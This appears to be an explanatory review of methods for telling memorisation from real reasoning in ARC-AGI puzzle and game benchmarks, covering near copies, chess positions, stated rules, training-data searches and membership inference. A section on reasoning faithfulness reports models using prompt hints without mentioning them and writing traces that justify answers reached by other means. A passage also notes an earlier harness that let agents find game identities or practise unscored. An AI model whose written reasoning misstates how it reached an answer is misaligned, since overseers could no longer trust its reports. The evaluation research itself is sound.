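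Tests that use near copies also need matched controls. Beger and colleagues showed models pairs of grids, some with a wrong output, and asked whether each pair followed the puzzle's rule. GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of human mistakes on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but 47% on a new handmade set, P-ARC. Familiarity with the public puzzles could explain this gap, but so could differences between the two sets. The P-ARC puzzles were harder, and their creators had designed some of the mistakes specially, while the public collection probably includes many obvious mistakes.

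The mistake a model makes on a near copy can help show whether it remembered the original puzzle. If a model fills the colouring puzzle's near copy with four light blue cells, it has given the original's answer. It may have remembered that answer, or it may have processed the examples superficially and made an easy mistake. To distinguish these, a researcher could write pairs of new puzzles that are as alike as the original and its near copy, then count how often the model gives one puzzle's answer to the other. If this happens much more often with public puzzles and their near copies, memory is the better explanation.

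### When a model has practised the alterations

Stable scores can also mislead, because developers often use the same alterations for training. The systems in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) trained on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, made by recolouring, rotating and reflecting it. *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (2026) used the same types of alteration. The NVARC team's public collection also contains millions of altered puzzles, which could end up in a commercial model's training data.

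Some systems can handle recoloured puzzles without training on them. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed so that when a puzzle's colours are rearranged, its answer stays the same except for the matching change of colours. If the network had memorised the answer to a puzzle, it would also solve every recoloured version, so a recolouring test would show no drop in performance even though the network was relying entirely on memory.

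New examples of a known rule are harder to prepare for, but developers train on those too. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) extended RE-ARC's method of generating such examples to all 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles. The generated examples contributed more to the system's gains on ARC-AGI-2 than any other measured factor.

Mondorf and colleagues measured how much this kind of practice can help. They trained a small network, with about 18 million weights, on three examples of each of their 1,600 puzzles, and it solved 17.6% of the test grids. With 24 examples per puzzle it solved 77.4%, more than any of the reasoning models they tested. The test grids were new, so the network had clearly learned something about each rule. But it needed eight times as many examples as a puzzle normally includes, so the higher score doesn't show that it could work out a rule from three.

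An evaluator should therefore choose alterations that the developer is unlikely to have used in training. Near copies with newly written rules are a good choice until they become public, because a solver has to read the examples to solve them.

### Grading chess positions by familiarity

Chess offers another way to vary familiarity, because databases record which positions people have played. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to estimate how familiar a position would be to a model without access to its training data. They made three sets of 500 positions:

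- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
- Near positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and did not appear in the database.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares.

They asked each model for the best move and used Stockfish, a chess engine, to measure how much worse the model's move was than the engine's choice, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. They tested three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5), along with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. The table covers the newer models.

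| Model | Measure | Familiar | Near | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| | Average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | Illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| | Average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | Illegal moves | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| | Average loss | 9 | 70 | 287 |

The GPT-5 rows use a different move notation and a shallower engine search, so small differences from the other models mean little.

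Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. A good move may be harder to find in a strange position, but the rules of chess are the same in every position. They expect a person who knows the rules to play more slowly in an unfamiliar position, but not to make more illegal moves.

But the player to move was also in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must deal with it immediately, which makes many normally legal moves illegal. Positions in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in the random set, depending on the model. Among positions without check, the pattern was weaker but did not disappear. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in near positions to 51.7% in random ones.

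Claude's 72% also includes replies that hit a length limit before giving a legal move. Leaving these out lowers the figure to 54.3%, though the remaining positions are not a random sample. Nobody tested people on the same positions. The study also used only one way of writing the board as text, and an unusual position produces an unusual string of characters, which may be harder for a model to process.

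Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss in all three sets, by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in near ones and 65% in random ones. The percentage reduction was smallest in random positions, which is part of why Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. But the absolute reduction was largest in random positions, so the figures are inconclusive.

The study shows that these models played much worse in unusual positions, but not how much of that was due to unfamiliarity and how much to difficulty, check or the text format. The method is also harder to apply to grid puzzles, because no public record shows how often each one appears in training data.

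### Hiding the identity of a game

A researcher can also remove a puzzle's name without changing the puzzle itself. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, did this for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. An earlier version of the test software had exposed enough information for an agent to find a game's real identifier, search the web, or start a second copy of the game for unscored practice.

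For the July 2026 study, Rodionov removed the identifiers and any mention of ARC from every file, setting and message the agent could see. The software also blocked web searches and second copies of the game. Under these conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels and scored about 99% with the most elaborate agent design.

If the controls worked, hiding the games' names prevented the model from looking up answers by name during the test, but it doesn't rule out memory from training. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, and Rodionov acknowledges that the model could have recognised a game from how the game looked or responded to moves. Every scored run hid the names, so the study can't show whether hiding them lowered the score.

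Changing the games themselves would be a stronger control. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) uses 20 families of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, each with ten visual designs. Five designs are available during development and five are held out. A colour can have a different role in each design. Some runs start after one to six random actions, so a fixed list of remembered moves would probably fail.

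Testing on new games goes further than altering existing ones. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 games, trying to make them unlike the public ones, and the researchers kept 25. Opus 5.5 solved every level it played in both the new and the public games, so there is no difference in its scores to interpret. GLM-5.3 Flash, a weaker model, solved 43% of levels in the new games and 40% in the public ones.

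GLM scored about the same on the public and new games, but this does not show that it gained nothing from any exposure to the public ones. The selection process took account of results from another model, Kimi, which solved 28% of levels in each set. If training had given Kimi an advantage on the public games, matching its scores would have favoured easier new games. GLM could then have had a similar advantage without scoring noticeably higher on the public games. Matching the games on the results of people who had never played any of them would avoid this problem.

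## Reading the solver's stated rules, reasoning and mistakes

A solver can produce a correct grid by working out the intended rule, using a shortcut that happens to fit, or remembering the answer. To tell these apart, evaluators also examine the rule the solver states, the reasoning it writes down and the mistakes it makes.

ARC-like benchmarks supply the correct output grids but not the rules behind them (*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, 2026), so evaluators who check a solver's stated rules usually have to write out the intended rules themselves first.

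### Right answers from unintended rules

Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and six colleagues asked models to state each puzzle's rule as well as produce the output grid in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, which first appeared in 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 all 480 test grids from ConceptARC, the handmade set of puzzles grouped by concept. Each model saw the puzzles once as rows of digits and once as images. The researchers compared the models' answers with grids and rules that people had produced from images in an earlier study.

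They sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- A correct-intended rule fits the examples and uses the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- A correct-unintended rule fits the examples in some other way.
- An incorrect rule fails on the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes and, if sizes were equal, choose the one with the lower colour number, though these numbers are only labels. The rule fitted every example but gave the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often and take the one with the second-smallest number, and this shortcut gave the right answer.

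The table shows results at medium reasoning effort, with Python available to the models. The last three columns divide up the correct grids only.

| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
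| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People | Images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

Given the puzzles as text, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure for people was about 7%, or 9% excluding the many human rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. This comparison favours people, because someone looking at a picture can't be misled by the numbers that stand for colours. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested people on grids of digits.

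According to the study's percentages for text, o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% when it stated an unintended one. More test grids won't expose every shortcut, though. One puzzle depends on which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom of the pile. Claude picked the colour whose cells filled the smallest share of the rectangle around them. That works on all the puzzle's test grids, but it would fail on a slightly different pile.

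A model that states an unintended rule that fits the examples probably worked from those examples rather than from memory. A correct grid with an incorrect rule is more suspicious, because the rule doesn't properly explain the answer. Such cases accounted for 6.3% of o3's correct grids with text input, but also for 5.0% of people's correct grids when unclassifiable rules are excluded, so they provide little evidence of recall. This check would also miss a model that remembered a grid and then invented a rule to fit it.

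The low scores on images don't show that the models had memorised the text versions either, because the models often misread the images. The researchers found that errors such as getting the grid's size or an object's position wrong affected about half of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%.

A single stated rule is also weak evidence of how a model usually solves a puzzle. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, the model's stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Some of this variation may come from how the rules were classified, since pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample of rules.

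### Gemini 3's colour code

A solver's reasoning can include information that wasn't in the puzzle. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained the grids as arrays of integers and no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's colours match ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

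This is unlikely to be a coincidence. A model matching ARC's ten colours to the ten digits at random would get both of these right one time in 90. It also doesn't look like another common code, since the standard numbering for text terminals makes 3 yellow and 6 cyan. The model had very probably learned the code from ARC material.

But the model didn't need to see the test puzzles to know the colour code. Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 uses the same code, which also appears in ARC Prize's guide and in research papers. The image prompt that Beger, Mitchell and colleagues used also lists the ten colours in the right order. Knowing that 6 means magenta doesn't reveal the answer to any puzzle, so the trace doesn't show that the hidden puzzles had leaked or that the model recalled an answer.

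*ARC-AGI-3* uses the trace to support the broader claim that leading models had trained on a dense sample of ARC-like puzzles. The trace is consistent with that claim, but a model that had read a few hundred public puzzles could have written the same words as one trained on a million generated puzzles. ARC Prize published only a short extract, so it is unclear how often the model used colour names or whether it always got them right.

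Evidence of a leak would have to be specific to the hidden puzzle, such as a trace that describes an example pair left out of the prompt.

Familiarity with the usual digits may still help a model. In the test that replaced digits with punctuation marks, GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles in each of two runs.

### Mistaking new games for old ones

A solver's mistakes can show which familiar pattern it is relying on. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private games. The foundation wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare these strategies with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

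The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for well-known ones, including Tetris, Sokoban, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 identified LS20, the symbol-matching game, as possibly Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle at a wall of bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's description of a game "with bricks at the top and a paddle". In CD82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to copy a picture, but GPT-5.5 treated the game as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle.

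Errors like these are useful because we can predict how a player with the wrong theory will act. A player who thinks LS20 is Breakout will try to line up a paddle with a ball, which doesn't help in LS20. If a model keeps following the old game's rules where they differ from the new game's, it is probably relying on the old pattern. Merely mentioning another game is weaker evidence. In AR25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but also considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi without settling on any.

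The same approach works for fixed grids. If a solver returns four black cells for the colouring puzzle, it may have looked for a colour in the left column, found only black, and spread the black.

GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for Breakout, which is also evidence that it had not memorised LS20. The game had been public since the 2025 preview, so the model may have trained on material about it, but anything it learned evidently helped little.

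A model can also succeed with a wrong theory. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of KA59 in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. Here the misleading pattern came at least partly from its own earlier success.

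In the most common failure, which didn't involve old games, models identified what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. By its sixth step in CD82, Opus had found that one key rotated the bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined them to copy the picture.

The foundation doesn't report how many runs showed each kind of error, or compare the models' reasoning with what people thought while playing. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test, so its traces come from a separate "analysis mode" that encouraged it to explain itself. It may have approached the games differently in that mode.

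### Whether traces reflect how a model gets its answer

The main objection to this kind of evidence is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. Training doesn't necessarily encourage faithful traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, rewarded correct answers and the right format without directly assessing the content of the reasoning.

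*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt. Models often used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A model could similarly use a memorised answer and then write out a plausible derivation from the examples.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on two large open models. On easy recall questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the probes could identify the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the model once a probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it shortened the text by up to 30%. If the same is true of grid puzzles, written reasoning will be least informative when a model is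 recalling an answer, so a tidy derivation is weak evidence that the model worked the answer out rather than recalled it.

A model's written reasoning may also justify a decision it has already made. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines how models decide whether to use a tool. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the model's internal activity to push it towards the opposite decision changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

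Other evidence suggests that models do rely on the reasoning they write. In experiments for *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped a model partway through its reasoning and asked for an answer. Of the questions it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 5% after the first step, and its accuracy improved as it wrote more. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform well. Solving a difficult grid puzzle probably does require reasoning, unless the model has memorised the puzzle, because filling in hundreds of cells takes far more working out than deciding whether to use a tool.

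Researchers can test a trace by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. For the colouring puzzle, they could edit an early step so that the coloured cell is green instead of light blue, then let the model continue. If it still answered light blue, the trace would be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. They should leave any stated final answer out of the edited trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that a model given a completed chain of reasoning tends to copy the answer written in it, even if it would have worked through the steps when writing its own reasoning.

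The objection matters less for some of the evidence above. Even if Gemini's written reasoning had no effect on the grid it produced, the model must have learned ARC's colour code somewhere. In ARC-AGI-3, evaluators can also compare a model's explanations with the actions it took.

A model's internal activity can also provide evidence of generalisation. Mondorf and colleagues examined how models represented their 1,600 new puzzles. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to cluster together even when their rules and layouts were quite different. This suggests that the models represent something the puzzles have in common, which they could not have got by memorising each one. But the clusters alone don't show that the models use this information to find their answers.

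### Running the stated rule

Evaluators can test a stated rule on new inputs rather than trust it. This shows whether the rule works, even if the model got its original answer another way.

Rules written in ordinary language are often too vague to check against the examples. "Spread the colour", for example, doesn't specify what to do with two coloured cells. *ARCANA* (2026) used a model to turn each proposed rule into a program, then ran the program and checked it against the examples. Some rules were difficult to express in code.

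Suppose a model's rule for the colouring puzzle is "fill the grid with the largest number". This gives the right output for every published grid, but a blue cell on a grey background separates it from the rule "spread the odd cell's colour":

```
Input      Odd cell's colour     Largest number
5 5        1 1                   5 5
5 1        1 1                   5 5
```

However, the rule "spread the colour that isn't black" would also fail on this input, even though it is a sensible reading of the original examples. The input is therefore an unfair test, like some of RE-ARC's broader examples.

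Beger and colleagues used this approach in PotARCin, their benchmark for testing whether models understand a puzzle's rule. They asked five models to write each rule as a program, then ran the programs on the original examples and on many new ones. The table compares the share of puzzles for which each model wrote a working program with the share for which it produced the right grid directly. P-ARC is their set of 50 new handmade puzzles.

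| Model | ARC-AGI-1: grid | ARC-AGI-1: program | P-ARC: grid | P-ARC: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 45.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 17.0% | 10.0% |

Apart from Kimi on ARC-AGI-1, every model did worse at writing a general program than at producing a single grid. Programs that crashed or didn't load explain only a small part of this, since 84% of the failed programs on ARC-AGI-1 ran and returned at least one wrong grid. Beger and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly inferred the wrong rule, though a mistake in coding the right rule could also produce a wrong grid.

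Once a program passes a broad test, the result seems reliable. Beger and colleagues ran GPT-5.4's successful programs for 20 puzzles on up to 10,000 further examples, and none failed.

A model that can write a correct program may still make mistakes when it has to use the rule in other ways. Across the five models, when the program passed a public puzzle's original examples and test, the model still misclassified about 7% of input-output pairs, got about 16% of its own new examples wrong, and failed in about 10% of its attempts to work backwards from an output to an input. Beger and colleagues describe many of these mistakes as models contradicting rules they had stated correctly. However, each test took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and may have inferred a different rule.

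Evaluators could similarly check a model's account of a game by comparing its predictions with what happens next. This would suit the compact symbolic notes that GPT-6 Astra kept on one ARC-AGI-3 game. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) includes an example of these notes.

A model's working program for a public puzzle could come from its training data, since RE-ARC and the Google programming contest both produced such programs. P-ARC has no older public solutions. Claude's success rate for programs fell from 66.8% on ARC-AGI-1 to 25.0% on P-ARC, while its rate for grids fell from 87.6% to 64.0%. Memorised programs could account for some of the larger fall for programs, but P-ARC is also harder, and harder rules may be especially difficult to turn into code.

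## Evidence from the training data and from controlled training

A model's answers and reasoning give only indirect evidence of what it trained on. Its developer can search the training data for a puzzle, and so can outsiders in the rare cases where all of it is public. Researchers without the data can test the model for signs that a puzzle was in it, or train their own models on data they choose.

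### Searching the data

The simplest search looks for an exact copy of the puzzle's text. A looser one cuts the puzzle into overlapping fragments, such as every run of eight digits, and counts how many appear in the training data. Another uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar items get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

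```
similarity  =  (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Text matching works badly on grids. For example, the copy below is the original turned 90 degrees clockwise, with blue changed to green and red changed to yellow.

```
            Original               Copy

            1 0 0                  0 3 3
            1 1 0                  0 3 0
            0 0 2                  4 0 0

As text     1 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 2      0 3 3 0 3 0 4 0 0
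```

The longest run of digits that the two texts share is "0 0". A search for such a short fragment would match almost every puzzle with a black background. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with ordinary text in *HUBBLE*, a study of memorisation in language models. They wanted to remove every training document that matched their test material, so they dropped any test material short enough to match unrelated documents.

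A better search first converts each grid to a standard form:

1. Write out the grid in all eight orientations.
2. In each version, renumber the colours in the order they appear, starting from 0.
3. Keep the version whose digits form the smallest number.

Both grids above become 0 0 1 0 1 1 2 0 0, so the search finds the match. For a whole puzzle, the program must apply the same changes to every grid, or it will lose the relationship between inputs and outputs. When Nguyen and Trinh checked their generated puzzles, they also compared individual input-output pairs, so they could have caught a puzzle that someone had split up.

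Even this search can't find the same rule applied to new grids, because the grids are different. If both rules exist as programs, a researcher can run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Nguyen and Trinh did this to remove duplicate rules from their collection, using 220 shared test grids for most families of rules. But puzzles on the web rarely come with a program.

Embeddings might find some of these related puzzles, but the similarity score could reflect something irrelevant, such as how much of each grid is black. Before trusting the scores, a researcher should check that known copies score higher than unrelated puzzles of the same size.

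### Tests that need only the model

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word, part of a word, or digit) given the text before it. Membership inference uses these probabilities to estimate whether a particular item was in the training data. The basic statistic is the loss, which is lower for text that the model finds more predictable:

```
loss  =  −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)
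```

Here n is the number of tokens. The loss is about 0.11 if a model gives every digit of a grid a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives every digit a probability of 0.1, as it would when guessing at random among ten colours.

A puzzle's answer is supposed to be predictable, so a low loss on it isn't good evidence of memorisation. A model that had worked out the colouring rule would give four light blue cells a high probability even if it hadn't been trained on the puzzle. The example inputs are more useful for detecting memorisation. Nothing in the first two examples of the colouring puzzle implies that the third will have a magenta cell at the bottom left, so a model that gave one a high probability had probably been trained on the puzzle.

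Other versions of the statistic try to adjust for text that is inherently easy to predict. Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few very improbable ones. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how spread out the model's predictions are at each position. The zlib method divides the loss by the text's compressed size, which is small for repetitive text such as a grid of one colour.

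All these methods require the probabilities that the model assigns to a text the tester chooses. A service that returns only the model's written answers doesn't provide these probabilities.

Wei and colleagues tested the methods on a model whose training data they knew. The table shows results for questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random question from the training data above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

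| Copies of the question in training | Loss | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The methods are nearly useless at detecting a question that appeared once in the training data, but very reliable for one that appeared 64 times. A negative result therefore can't rule out that a puzzle appeared there once.

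A positive result is also hard to interpret unless the seen and unseen items are otherwise similar. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as the seen items and later articles as the unseen ones. Other researchers found that clues such as dates were enough to tell the two groups apart, so a method could do well without detecting memorisation. Comparing ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with newer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles could mislead in the same way, because the newer puzzles are more complicated.

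The order test looks for signs that a model trained on a whole dataset. A published file lists its items in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. Researchers measure how probable the model finds the items in the published order, then repeat this with the items shuffled many times. If the model has never seen the file and the published order is arbitrary, the published order should be no more probable than a typical shuffled one. The p-value is:

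```
       1 + number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one
p  =  -------------------------------------------------------------------------
                         1 + number of shuffled orders
```

If none of 999 shuffled orders is as probable as the published one, p is 0.001. The test needs the same access to probabilities as membership inference, but not a set of comparable unseen puzzles, because it compares the dataset with shuffled copies of itself.

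Researchers could also apply it to the examples within each puzzle. Three examples can appear in six orders. Across 400 such puzzles, the model would assign the published order the highest probability in about 67 by chance, and in more than 81 only about 2% of the time. But designers don't always choose the order at random. The colouring puzzle's examples use blue, yellow and magenta, which are coded as 1, 4 and 6, and a model might assign a higher probability to rising numbers even if it had never seen the puzzle.

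The order test also misses items that entered the training data separately. Wei and colleagues inserted each test question on its own at random points in training, so a model could have seen a question 256 times without learning anything about its place in the published list.

### Planting test questions in the training data

Wei and colleagues trained Hubble, a set of language models, to measure memorisation directly. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion weights), two amounts of text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), and two versions of the training data. The standard version was ordinary web text, and the perturbed version added book passages, biographies and test questions to it.

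The questions came from several published tests, including PopQA, which asks for facts, and WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted material, so that they would know how many times each item appeared. They then randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though they used only part of this range for some datasets. Together, the additions made up 0.08% of the smaller body of training text.

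Searching the training data can't establish whether a copy of a question helped the model, which might have answered correctly anyway because the question was easy. Hubble randomly selected which questions to plant in its models' training data, so a consistent advantage on those questions must come from the models having seen them.

Among the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. But seeing some questions from a test generally did not make the perturbed models better than the standard ones on questions they had not seen, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some settings of HellaSwag. The perturbed models did worse than the standard ones on unseen WinoGrande questions.

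WinoGrande questions come in pairs that differ by a word or so but have opposite answers. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The perturbed models did worse on the partners of planted questions than on unseen questions, which is the kind of failure that near copies of grid puzzles are meant to expose. The models also did worse on planted questions in a new format, such as multiple choice instead of filling in a blank, than on unseen questions.

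A near copy of a test question in the training data doesn't always help a model answer it. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded MMLU questions, and these models failed to answer the original versions. But models trained on reworded biographies could recall facts from them. Finding a near copy of a puzzle therefore isn't enough to show that it raised a model's score.

It's hard to say how much one stray copy of a grid puzzle would help a commercial model. Training on five times as much text weakened memorisation in nearly every task, and Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as Hubble's larger models. But models with 8 billion weights memorised more than those with 1 billion, and many commercial models are larger still.

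The final model did not retain planted items that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Puzzles that a developer adds near the end of training are therefore probably more of a concern than a puzzle that a web crawler collected years ago.

The experiment provides less evidence about dense sampling. Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of test questions was too few to teach a model the general task, and none of the planted material included grid puzzles. A model trained on a million generated puzzles might learn something that transfers to new ones.

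### Small solvers with known training data

Researchers have built several small solvers trained only on puzzles, so none of them could have learned ARC puzzles from the web. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues released in June 2025. It has only 27 million weights, far fewer than a commercial language model, but it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1.

HRM's training data included the solved examples from both the training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles, along with rotated, reflected and recoloured copies, but never the test answers. Each puzzle also had its own identifying code. Unusually, HRM receives the test input and the puzzle's code at test time, but not the examples, so whatever it has learned about the puzzle's rule must already be in its weights.

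ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested which parts of the system mattered by removing or replacing them. Replacing the brain-inspired hierarchical design with an ordinary network of similar size made little difference. An outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its answer, contributed much more, especially during training. The altered copies of each puzzle were also essential, but 300 per puzzle were enough, whereas the original paper used 1,000.

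The most relevant test trained HRM only on the evaluation puzzles' own examples, leaving out the 400 training puzzles and the 160 puzzles from ConceptARC. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, an outside summary, reports that the score fell from 41% to 31%, so HRM kept about three quarters of its score. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the specific tasks in the test.

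HRM had no access to the answers, so "memorising solutions" can't mean that it stored them. It stored something closer to a rule for each puzzle, which it then applied to a new input. The 31% doesn't show that HRM learned each puzzle separately, because it still trained on the examples from all the evaluation puzzles together. What it learned about symmetry from one puzzle could have helped it with another.

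The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a simpler design and only about 7 million weights. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) replaced each puzzle's code with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell to zero. Without the code, TRM has no information about which rule to use, like a person who sees the test input but none of the examples. The drop therefore isn't evidence of contamination by itself, but it shows that TRM's knowledge of each rule is tied to the puzzle's code, so the model can't solve a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples.

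Part of TRM's score comes from extra computation at test time. Combining 1,000 answers by majority vote raised accuracy by 10.75 percentage points over a single answer.

CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It uses the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of that data. A network that has found the pattern in a puzzle needs less extra information to reproduce the known grids, and it uses the same pattern to fill in the missing answer.

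The table compares these systems with the two small solvers from earlier. Most scores are for public puzzles. ARC Prize supplies the figures for TRM and the ARC-AGI-2 figure for CompressARC.

| Solver | Source of what it knows | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Examples from the training and evaluation puzzles, plus ConceptARC | 41% | – |
| HRM, reduced training | Examples from the evaluation puzzles only | 31% | – |
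| TRM | ARC puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles | about 45% | about 8% |
| Vakde's model | Training puzzles and examples from the evaluation puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | The single puzzle it is solving | 20% | about 4% |
| Case and Danger's program | Hand-written pattern-matchers and no neural network | – | 13.33% |

CompressARC's 20% doesn't measure how much of a larger model's score is real generalisation, because a larger model may find rules that CompressARC can't. The 11-point gap between CompressARC and the reduced HRM also doesn't measure what HRM learned by training on many puzzles together, because the two systems have completely different designs.

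The developers of these solvers also had the public answers while they worked. They could try different numbers of altered copies or different network sizes and keep whatever scored best, so the answers could have influenced the design even if the training data contained none of them.

### The 2026 competition results

The ARC Prize 2026 competitions tested open systems offline on puzzles that their developers had not seen. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that private scores again decided the ARC-AGI-2 winners, while semi-private scores set the public standings. Separating the two mattered because 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across both competitions.

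Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Chen came second. All the winning solutions are open source.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), by another competitor, calls the offline ARC-AGI-3 test an "uncontaminated measure of out-of-distribution reasoning". This is a fair description of the hidden games but too strong a claim about the systems, which may have trained on many similar games beforehand. Open-source code doesn't show whether they did. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but outsiders can't check what it was trained on unless its developer also publishes the training data, as Wei and colleagues did for Hubble.

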